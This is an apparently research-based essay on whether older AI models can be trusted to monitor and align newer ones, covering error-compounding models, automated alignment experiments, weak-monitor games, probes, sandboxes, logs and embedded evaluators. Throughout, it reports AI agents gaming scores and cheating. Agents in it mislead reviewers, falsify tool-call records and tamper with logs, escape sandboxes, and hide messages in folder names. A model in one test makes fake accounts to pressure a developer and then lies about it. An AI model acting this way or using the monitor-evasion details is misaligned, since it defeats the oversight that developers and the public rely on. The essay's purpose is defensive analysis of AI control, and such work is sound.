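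Confidentiality makes it harder to use another company's model as a monitor. The transcripts of a developer's internal agents may contain unreleased code, security weaknesses and reasoning that the developer hides even from its customers, so sending them to a competitor would be risky. The developer could instead keep the transcripts private by running another company's open-weight model on its own servers. The small open-weight models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* averaged only 66% accuracy as judges, compared with 92% for the three leading models. But Jha's best monitor, which was also open-weight, found backdoors far better than most of the others in his test, so a monitor run this way need not be very weak.

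## Why safe scaling comes to depend on alignment already achieved

Any model used as a monitor had to be checked when it was new, and older models now do much of that checking. Developers use older models to build training environments, to write and grade tests such as Petri's, and to monitor new agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say that their frontier models have contributed to their own development, according to Transformer. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) thinks there is at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement.

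*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at UK AISI, sketches how a developer might rely on this. Copies of the current model, Agent N, work with human researchers on aligning the next one, Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of:

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming is high enough, the developer deploys it. Agent N+1 then helps to assess Agent N+2, and people do less of the work each time. The plan requires a first agent, Agent 0, that is not scheming, and people have to establish that without help from an earlier agent they trust.

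Any doubt about the older model carries over to the newer one. Suppose 10% of new models have a serious hidden fault. Suppose also that an honest older model would catch 90% of the faulty models and pass all the good ones, while a dishonest one would pass every model.

| Chance that the older model is honest | Chance that a model it passes is faulty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 3.0% |
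| 50% | 5.8% |

Better detection can't remove this doubt. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the older model is honest. Even if an honest reviewer would catch every fault, a newer model that it approves still has a 2.2% chance of being faulty. The real figure would probably be higher, because the older model also helped train the newer one and could have introduced the fault itself.

### What the older model has to get right

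The older model has to be honest and careful on this job, even if it isn't aligned in every other respect. That means looking properly, reporting what it finds and admitting when it is unsure. A model that flatters people about their poetry might still do this well, but a perfectly polite chatbot might do it badly if it skims long transcripts or leaves out findings that reflect poorly on its own earlier work.

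But it is hard for a model to stay honest when reviewing other agents for safety. Often nobody will check its verdict, the agent under review may be its own successor, and reporting a problem could delay a release. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in chatbot roles is very little evidence of how models will behave when they are more capable and work more independently. Greenblatt told the same publication that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because they would lose reward for it. A model with that habit could still be acceptable in many products, but it would be close to useless as a safety reviewer.

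Faults may also spread from one kind of task to another. Transformer mentions models that learned to hack rewards and also tried to sabotage safety research. So although honesty on a particular job is an easier standard to meet than full alignment, it may not be much easier to verify. Researchers also have not agreed on how honest a model needs to be.

### Whether errors build up or settle

Two simple models give opposite answers about what happens over many generations. Both are illustrations, since nobody can measure alignment as a single percentage.

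In the compounding model, each generation keeps 99.9% of the last one's alignment. After 500 generations, the share left is:

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

Clark published this calculation in May 2026 as an example of how errors compound when an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate. After 50 generations, accuracy falls to 95%. 500 generations would take 250 years at two a year, but less than ten years at one a week.

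The 0.1% could also stand for the chance that a generation goes wrong in a way people can never undo. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a formula for the "control half-life", the time until the chance of having lost control reaches 50%. If *p* is the risk per generation, the half-life in generations is:

ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

A risk of 0.1% gives 693 generations, 1% gives 69, and 10% gives fewer than seven.

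In the correcting model, people and their monitors repair some of the damage. Each generation adds an error *d* and removes a share *c* of the error it inherited:

next error = (1 − *c*) × current error + *d*

The error stops growing when the amount removed equals the amount added, which happens at *d*/*c*. If each generation adds 0.1 percentage points, the results are:

| Share of error corrected (*c*) | Error after 50 generations | Error after 500 generations | Final level (*d*/*c*) |
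|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Even quite poor correction keeps the error bounded, so the correcting model looks much more hopeful. But *c* is not a constant of nature. A monitor has to notice the error and report it, and then somebody has to fix it:

*c* = share noticed × share reported × share fixed

If monitors notice half of the error, report half of what they notice, and engineers fix 40% of that, *c* is 10%. If the monitors report nothing, *c* is zero however good the engineers are. The share that engineers fix can also be low, because a developer can remove a symptom and leave its cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out which training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes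 would reliably address the cause.

An average value of *c* can also hide errors that nobody corrects. Suppose the monitors can't see a fifth of each generation's new error, perhaps because they share it. If *c* is 10% for the rest, the visible error settles at 0.8%, which looks stable and reassuring to the developer, while the invisible error reaches 10% after 500 generations.

Finally, *c* may fall as the error grows, because the monitors come from the same line of models. Suppose *c* is 10% when the models are perfectly aligned and declines steadily to zero when the error reaches 10%. With the same *d*, the error settles at about 1.1% if it starts below 8.9%. If it starts above 8.9%, the monitors remove less error than each generation adds, and the error grows without limit. Two developers using identical methods could therefore get opposite results because one started with a better-aligned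 model. If *d* were 0.3 points instead of 0.1, the error would grow from any starting point.

Whether someone expects errors to settle or compound depends on whether they assume the monitors are already honest enough to keep *c* well above zero. The arithmetic doesn't determine which assumption is correct.

### The case for bootstrapping

The most optimistic answer is that a roughly trustworthy model would help to make itself more trustworthy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued this in a 2017 essay about corrigibility, by which he meant, more or less, an agent's disposition to keep people informed, help them notice its mistakes and let them correct it. A mostly corrigible agent would want to fix the ways in which it isn't corrigible, because its overseers would want that. Developers would then only have to start with an agent that is corrigible enough, much as in the example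 with the 8.9% threshold.

Such an agent can only help to correct faults it recognises as faults. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an experiment in which UK AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited during hacking tests. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Often they acknowledged the action but presented it as allowed. Even if models like these sincerely wanted to be corrected, they might not report many of the faults that people would need to correct. This doesn't refute Christiano, who was describing an agent that may not exist yet, but it is a reason to doubt that today's models are close enough to that agent to serve as a starting point.

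Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has a more modest goal. In 2022 he proposed building a minimal AI system that could do alignment research, and OpenAI's Superalignment team, which he co-led, adopted a similar aim in 2023. He thinks building a model that matches human alignment researchers, and that people trust to do the work well, is much easier than aligning a superhuman model directly. Leike conceded in January that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman.

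Joe Carlsmith, now also at Anthropic, extends this by arguing that building an AI researcher as good as the top human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence without help, they could also build the researcher and use it to get there much faster. If they couldn't, they might still manage to build the researcher, which could help them with the rest. Speed matters to Carlsmith because AI may soon accelerate work on capabilities, and safety work that still depended on slow and scarce human labor would probably not be finished in time.

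This is a good argument for preferring AI help to working alone, but it doesn't show that either route will succeed. Carlsmith lists many ways to fail. The models might sabotage the research or deliberately hold back. There are few examples of good alignment research to train on and few experts to give feedback. Developers might also build the automated researcher but not give it enough time or computing power. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he adds that AI systems powerful enough to help much with safety would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so they would need to be substantially aligned before people could safely use them.

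Carlsmith does not think people have to hand over control as soon as such a researcher exists. They could let it work without waiting for approval and intervene only when they saw a problem. This preserves a human check in principle, but only on problems that people, or monitors they trust, can see.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well AI can do alignment research. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on fixing one alignment failure at a time in small open-weight models. The ten failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs).

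Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent posted the scores where the other agents could see them. The teams continued for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

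(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

The evaluator combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. This made it hard to do well by exploiting one test. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark secret from them to check whether improvements carried over. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

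The best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the researchers let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over, which suggests that this approach can fix a failure only if there are several good tests for it.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to come up with an idea, and the 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The comparison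 is therefore better evidence about cost than about talent. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost less than $1,000 for 48 hours, not counting the processors they trained on, while one person at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

In the experiment closest to bootstrapping, Claude Sonnet 5 trained a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two models score 156 and 158, respectively, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. Sonnet 5 started with an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

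This is an impressive result, but the two models were nearly equal in ability, and the early version had already had some training with alignment-relevant data. The score also came from Petri audits, which Sonnet 5 was optimizing for, whereas the experiments with small models used Petri only as a final test. And the experiment measured ten known failures, so it can't show whether the model developed any others.

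Other copies of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the agents' code before it ran, but the agents still sometimes cheated. A monitor later scanned all 1,601 attempts for suspected cheating, and Opus 4.8 read the flagged ones in full and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its code. One agent planned to include banned material and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the cheating affected the reported methods, and Chen and colleagues don't think the agents were trying hard to avoid detection. But the true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because that figure includes only attempts the monitor flagged and Opus 4.8 was judging the work of its own copies.

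### Work that is hard to check

Anthropic's agents worked on problems with a numerical measure of success. The main objection to automating the rest of alignment research is that much of it has no such measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because training on human approval will then teach a model to make the mistakes that people approve of.

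Deciding whether a new model is safe involves several tasks of this kind. Researchers can't put the model in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to test something else and judge how much they can infer from the result. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw.

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and it passes ten studies that test for scheming. A safe model would certainly pass each study, and a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models work. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and if it is, a scheming model would pass all of them. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 40,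 or 100 times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the studies.

Human researchers face the same problem, but UK AISI's researchers expect it to be worse with AI. Training on human feedback leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. AI agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model. They produce far more research than people can review, and might eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

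Even a careful and honest Agent N could mistakenly convince itself and everyone else that Agent N+1 was safe. In most sciences, researchers discover such mistakes through later experiments. For example, nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and recovered from the error with little harm. But a developer that deploys a scheming model may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

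Carlsmith accepts that conceptual work is hard to evaluate, but thinks much alignment research is more like ordinary science, with experiments that can prove an idea wrong. He would automate that empirical work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work, for instance by testing scalable oversight methods or studying how training on easy tasks affects behaviour on hard ones. That order seems right. The results from Anthropic's agents make it more plausible that empirical work can be automated, but, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, they are not evidence about whether this will lead to better ways of checking conceptual work.

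Carlsmith also points out that people judge research partly by who produced it. A scientist who can't check every step of a colleague's work may still have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. People have much less evidence of this kind about AIs that do research. The harder the work is to check directly, the more its value depends on the honesty of the person or AI that did it.

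Checking may also be slow. The agents could try about 150 methods per failure because each took only half an hour to train. If a failure appeared only after an agent had worked for two days, five agents could test just five methods in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. If it does, that would support Greenblatt's view that agents' abilities are outgrowing people's understanding of them.

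### Weaker monitors that people trust more

A developer that doesn't trust its newest model to check others could use an older, weaker one that it has more reason to trust. How well this works depends on the capability gap between the monitor and the agent. Engels and colleagues tried to measure this effect with four games, each between a monitor and a model trying to defeat it.

They rated the models with the Elo system from chess. If the monitor's rating in a game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the monitor's chance of winning is:

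1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a monitor 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then compared ratings in each game with the models' general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. From these they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher than the monitor's:

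| Game | What the monitor has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out, with four fellow villagers, which player is secretly killing the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is hardly better than the others, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally fell further with larger gaps.

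These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which the monitor checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so more steps are not always better. Suppose the target is 800 points more capable than the monitor, but oversight is easier than evasion, which gives the monitor a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal ability. Checking the target directly succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps succeed 25% of the time, four steps 33%, and eight steps only 27%, because the small risks at each step add up. If the monitor had no advantage against an equal opponent, a single step would be best.

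A monitor would need a lead of about 1,200 points in the game itself to succeed 99.9% of the time at each step, as in the compounding model. Monitors did not have anything close to that lead against stronger opponents in any of the four games.

The exact percentages probably won't carry over to real monitoring. The games used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the researchers told the opponents to deceive, and the backdoors were simpler than real attacks. More capable models also won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and they were no better at hiding a working backdoor from the monitor. In Debate and Wargames, general ability helped monitors but made little difference to their opponents. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can choose forms of oversight in which a smarter opponent gains little.

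A weak monitor can also make up for some of the gap if it has better information. In Backdoor Code, the monitor saw only the finished program, without comments, but a real monitor can often read the agent's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring in the spring, in which a METR researcher played a hostile model and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This is a strong reason to keep agents' reasoning readable, and it makes GPT-6 Astra's less revealing reasoning more worrying for anyone planning to rely on weaker monitors.

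People often trust weaker models because they seem incapable of sophisticated deception, not because they have shown good motives. METR found that the agents of early 2026 were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. A model that can't anticipate an adversary is unlikely to plot successfully against its developer, but it is also badly equipped to catch a model that can.

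### How trustworthy current models are

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the broadest outside assessment of the models that might do this checking. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used them. METR collected 44 incidents and concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions, either to finish the task or to look as if they had. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

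One of these incidents bears directly on whether AI can be trusted to evaluate AI. An agent that was supposed to estimate a quantity accidentally saw the right answer, then deliberately widened its confidence interval so that its result would not look "implausibly tight". A safety assessment based on estimates like that would be worthless, and a reader would have no obvious way to tell.

METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It thought agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The evidence from early 2026 therefore points more towards agents that cut corners and cover it up than towards agents with long-term plans. This behavior is less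 frightening than long-term planning, but it is enough to make a safety review unreliable.

How often models misbehave depends heavily on what they are doing. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 of OpenAI employees' coding tasks. The figure comes from the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks. Transformer notes that this was well above the rate for GPT-5.5. The examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. OpenAI blamed overeagerness and a tendency to read instructions too permissively. Both might matter less in a monitor that can only read and report, though invented results would matter just as much.

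Models misbehave much more often on harder tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites system cards reporting that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such a task 29% of the time. In UK AISI's hacking tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Reviewing a more capable successor is presumably closer to these hard cases than to an employee's everyday coding, so the low rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that a model can be trusted with that job.

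More capable models did not clearly cheat more in UK AISI's tests, and the institute thinks that training methods, including alignment training, have a large effect. Differences between developers' models support this view. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, had a 39% chance, and Grok had a 78% chance. Developers can apparently do a lot to make their models more honest, at least as far as these tests can detect.

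A model may not keep to its developer's stated standards. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive. Yet Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reports that, in a UK AISI test of hacking ability, a Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to press a human developer to accept it, and then told people it had been an innocent mistake. The test asked for hacking but did not authorise deceiving real people. A model that invents an innocent explanation when caught would be a poor choice to investigate another model's explanations.

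People can still check some of these findings without relying on an older model. UK AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for all of its published capability evaluations to check that cheating hasn't inflated the results. That is feasible for a few hundred runs per model, such as the 475 runs of GPT-5.4 in the hacking tests. A developer's overall judgement that its models are safe is much harder for outsiders to check. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case on behalf of METR, using only the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says the company removed nothing and the review's conclusions did not change.

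## Safeguards that do not depend on an honest monitor

Nobody can yet verify that a monitor is honest, so developers also need safeguards that work even if it is dishonest. The simplest are limits that ordinary software places on what an agent can do.

### Permissions, isolation and network logs

If an agent's credentials don't allow it to delete backups, it can't delete them, whatever it intends or its monitor reports. Charnock and colleagues describe several safeguards of this kind. Google's policy engines compare each action an agent proposes with fixed rules, then allow it, block it or ask the user. Sandboxes limit which files and networks an agent can reach. Developers can also restrict computing power, because an agent with access to spare processors could keep itself running without anyone knowing.

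These checks scale well because software can compare an action with a rule in a fraction of a second. An agent also can't get an exception to a fixed rule by arguing for one. Mistakes in the set-up are a bigger problem. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July through a flaw in a package proxy, a service that fetches software. One of Meta's models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured its sandbox, and Anthropic's supposedly isolated test machines had live internet access. Anthropic also reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes.

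Developers can look for such holes by telling a capable model to break out. A successful escape proves that a hole exists, even if the model is dishonest, but a failed attempt proves much less because the model could have held back on purpose.

Simon Willison, a technology blogger, would rely less on AI monitors and more on conventional security. According to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*, he warns that a malicious agent may try to fool an AI it suspects is watching it, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to fool their scorer. He prefers detailed logs of what an agent does, which people can process with ordinary tools. He blames much of what went wrong at the AI companies on poor basic security, and says neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its agents' network traffic closely enough. Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, told the same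 reporters that little of this is new to security specialists. According to Inc. Russia, he would control agents' network access by the same principles as ordinary users' access.

The Hugging Face attack largely supports Willison. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the public internet, so a program could have raised an alarm about any unexpected connection without judging its purpose. The agents first reached the internet almost three days before they extracted data from Hugging Face. But they got out through an approved proxy service, so a log of their own connections might have shown only requests to the proxy. OpenAI would also have needed a log of the proxy's outgoing connections and a list of the sites it was allowed to contact.

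In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that securing more capable agents is still an unsolved problem.

One reason is that an agent can use an allowed tool for a forbidden purpose. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss this. For example, the attackers' message board began when an agent that could create folders used the folders' names to send messages, which no rule about who may create folders would have caught.

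More specific rules can help. One of OpenAI's agents tried to get Australian medical spending data, was denied access by the site, and then tried another route. Arora thinks a monitoring system should treat a denial followed by a different attempt as a warning sign. Software can detect that sequence, but agents also run into denials during honest work, for example when a login expires. If 20% of runs contained such a sequence, a developer with a million runs a day would get 200,000 alerts a day, and an AI monitor would probably have to judge which attempts were acceptable.

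Arora also points out that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". Many organisations never write down what their agents may do, and an agent's access can grow one tool at a time without anyone reviewing the total. Permissions are easy to enforce, but people still have to decide what they should be.

Logs are useful only if agents can't alter them. In the Hugging Face attack, about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. Arora says roughly one in five of the agents tried to tamper with their records, a higher figure that may include failed attempts. A developer can reduce this risk by sending each entry immediately to a separate machine for which the agents have no credentials. It can also give each entry a fingerprint that depends on all the earlier ones:

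new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint + new entry)

A hash is a short code that changes unpredictably if any part of its input changes. Each log entry can be stored with a hash computed from that entry and the previous hash. If an agent later edits entry 500, the hashes from that entry onwards no longer match, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. This protects only entries already in the log. An agent that controls the program that writes the entries can record a false one from the start. The network equipment outside the sandbox should therefore keep its own log, though if the traffic is encrypted, that log may show only where the data went and how much was sent.

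### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for deception in the computation behind a model's words. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates, for instance, how likely it is that the model is being deceptive. A simple probe multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

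score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

P(deceptive) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

To find the weights, researchers record activations from many answers that they have labelled honest or deceptive. A program then adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Suppose the first activation averages 0.2 in honest answers and 0.8 in deceptive ones, and the others don't differ. The program might set the first weight to 10, the other weights to 0 and *b* to −5. A first activation of 0.7 then gives a score of 2 and an 88% probability of deception, while 0.2 gives a score of −3 and a probability of about 5%.

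Probes add almost no computation. If a model does 100 billion multiplications for each token and the probe reads 8,000 activations, the probe adds less than a millionth to the total. Probes also don't need the model to write out its reasoning, which is becoming more important. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought. When told to underperform on purpose, Astra could also do so in ways that evaded monitors designed to detect it.

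There is still little evidence that probes can catch an agent that deceives people on its own initiative. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity, offers a product called Silico that uses these small classifiers. Inc. Russia reports the argument that internal signals are harder to fake than outward behaviour. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how often probes catch deception. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* shows that a probe can score well for the wrong reason, since the probes it tested mostly detected the researchers' instruction to collude.

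The same thing could happen in the example above. If the researchers got their deceptive answers by telling the model to lie, the first activation might represent the instruction rather than the lie. In a model that lied without being told to, that activation might stay at 0.2, and the probe would give a 5% chance of deception.

Probes still depend on ground truth, because researchers need labelled examples of the kind of deception they want to detect. Getting a model to lie on request is much easier than establishing that it lied spontaneously. A probe has no motive to protect an agent, but it can still misclassify every case that matters. As with other monitors, training a model against a probe could also teach the model to evade it.

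### Outside evaluators inside the company

People working inside a company can check things that they could not learn from transcripts or a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show whether the company's monitors cover all of its agents or how its staff respond to alerts.

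In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, set out a detailed proposal for embedded assessments. Evaluators would examine the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. They would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any further request. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

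Under the proposal, evaluators would work continuously, because monitoring systems change too often for findings from occasional visits to stay relevant. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive information but not findings they disliked, and evaluators would say whether the omissions affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if that failed. The proposal also suggests that evaluators wait before joining a competitor, to protect the company's secrets.

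Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the pilots, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises all four.

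| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a separate test of monitoring has preliminary agreement |
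| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internal activity | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI is under much more outside scrutiny than it was a year earlier, but the assessors have far less access than an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such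 assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The limits on conversation matter because evaluators don't always know what to ask. During the Hugging Face investigation, a search for attempts to deceive people missed falsified records that the attackers had intended for a scorer. An employee who knew about a problem could have pointed the investigators to it in one sentence. Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

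*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because it lets readers distinguish the areas Apollo examined from those it could not. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

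Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will itself pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

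An evaluator with no commercial ties to a developer may still depend on the developer's model to read the evidence. The Hugging Face investigators reached their own conclusions, but they used OpenAI's model to read the records, so their evidence was only partly independent of OpenAI. Any slant in the model's summaries could have reached their report without anyone at OpenAI interfering.

Six evaluators reading full-time for four months would finish just under 6,000 transcripts of 10,000 words each, too few to find rare faults. They would still need an AI reader, but they could make their evidence more independent by adding a second AI reader from another developer, testing both with planted faults, and checking important claims against logs or interviews.

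Evaluators are also scarce, so Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to burden them more than developers. Qualified organisations may have to take staff off pre-release model testing. Doubling the number of agents would not necessarily double the number of evaluators needed, since a flaw in one monitoring system can affect all the agents.

### Running fewer agents

A developer that can't oversee its agents can run fewer of them. If the rate of serious misbehaviour per run stays the same, halving the number of runs halves the expected number of incidents, whether or not a monitor is honest. But the developer also loses half of the useful work.

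A developer could instead limit the number of agents it runs to what people can review. Suppose ten reviewers each check 48 flags a day and 0.5% of runs produce a flag. They can keep up with 96,000 runs a day, so a developer that wanted a million would have to hire about 95 more reviewers or wait. It could also pause its agents automatically whenever the queue of unchecked flags grew too long.

But a dishonest monitor could defeat this rule by flagging nothing, because the queue would then always be empty and the agents would never stop. The trigger should therefore include things that ordinary software can count, such as runs with incomplete logs, transcripts that no monitor has read, and planted faults that the monitor failed to flag.

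In September 2026, OpenAI suggested a more demanding safeguard for training, in which safety cases would cover monitoring before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also wants clear thresholds for intervention and the ability to halt a run that crosses them. The main advantage of a safety case is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Besides reporting a lack of alerts, the developer would have to explain why its monitors would have raised one if something were wrong.

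That explanation could still rest on AI monitors and graders, so outsiders need to test it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will examine four, including the claims that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Evaluators can partly check the first by inspecting the training data and rewards. The second is harder to check because it depends on whether monitors would have noticed an attempt.

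The strongest objection to pausing is that it is expensive and competitors may not pause too. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has said the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that pauses voluntarily accepts the expense and delay without knowing whether anything was wrong, and it may fear that a less careful rival will take the lead. The US government has done little to remove this fear. CNBC reports that President Trump intends to leave AI companies largely to police themselves because he doesn't want to impede the industry's growth.

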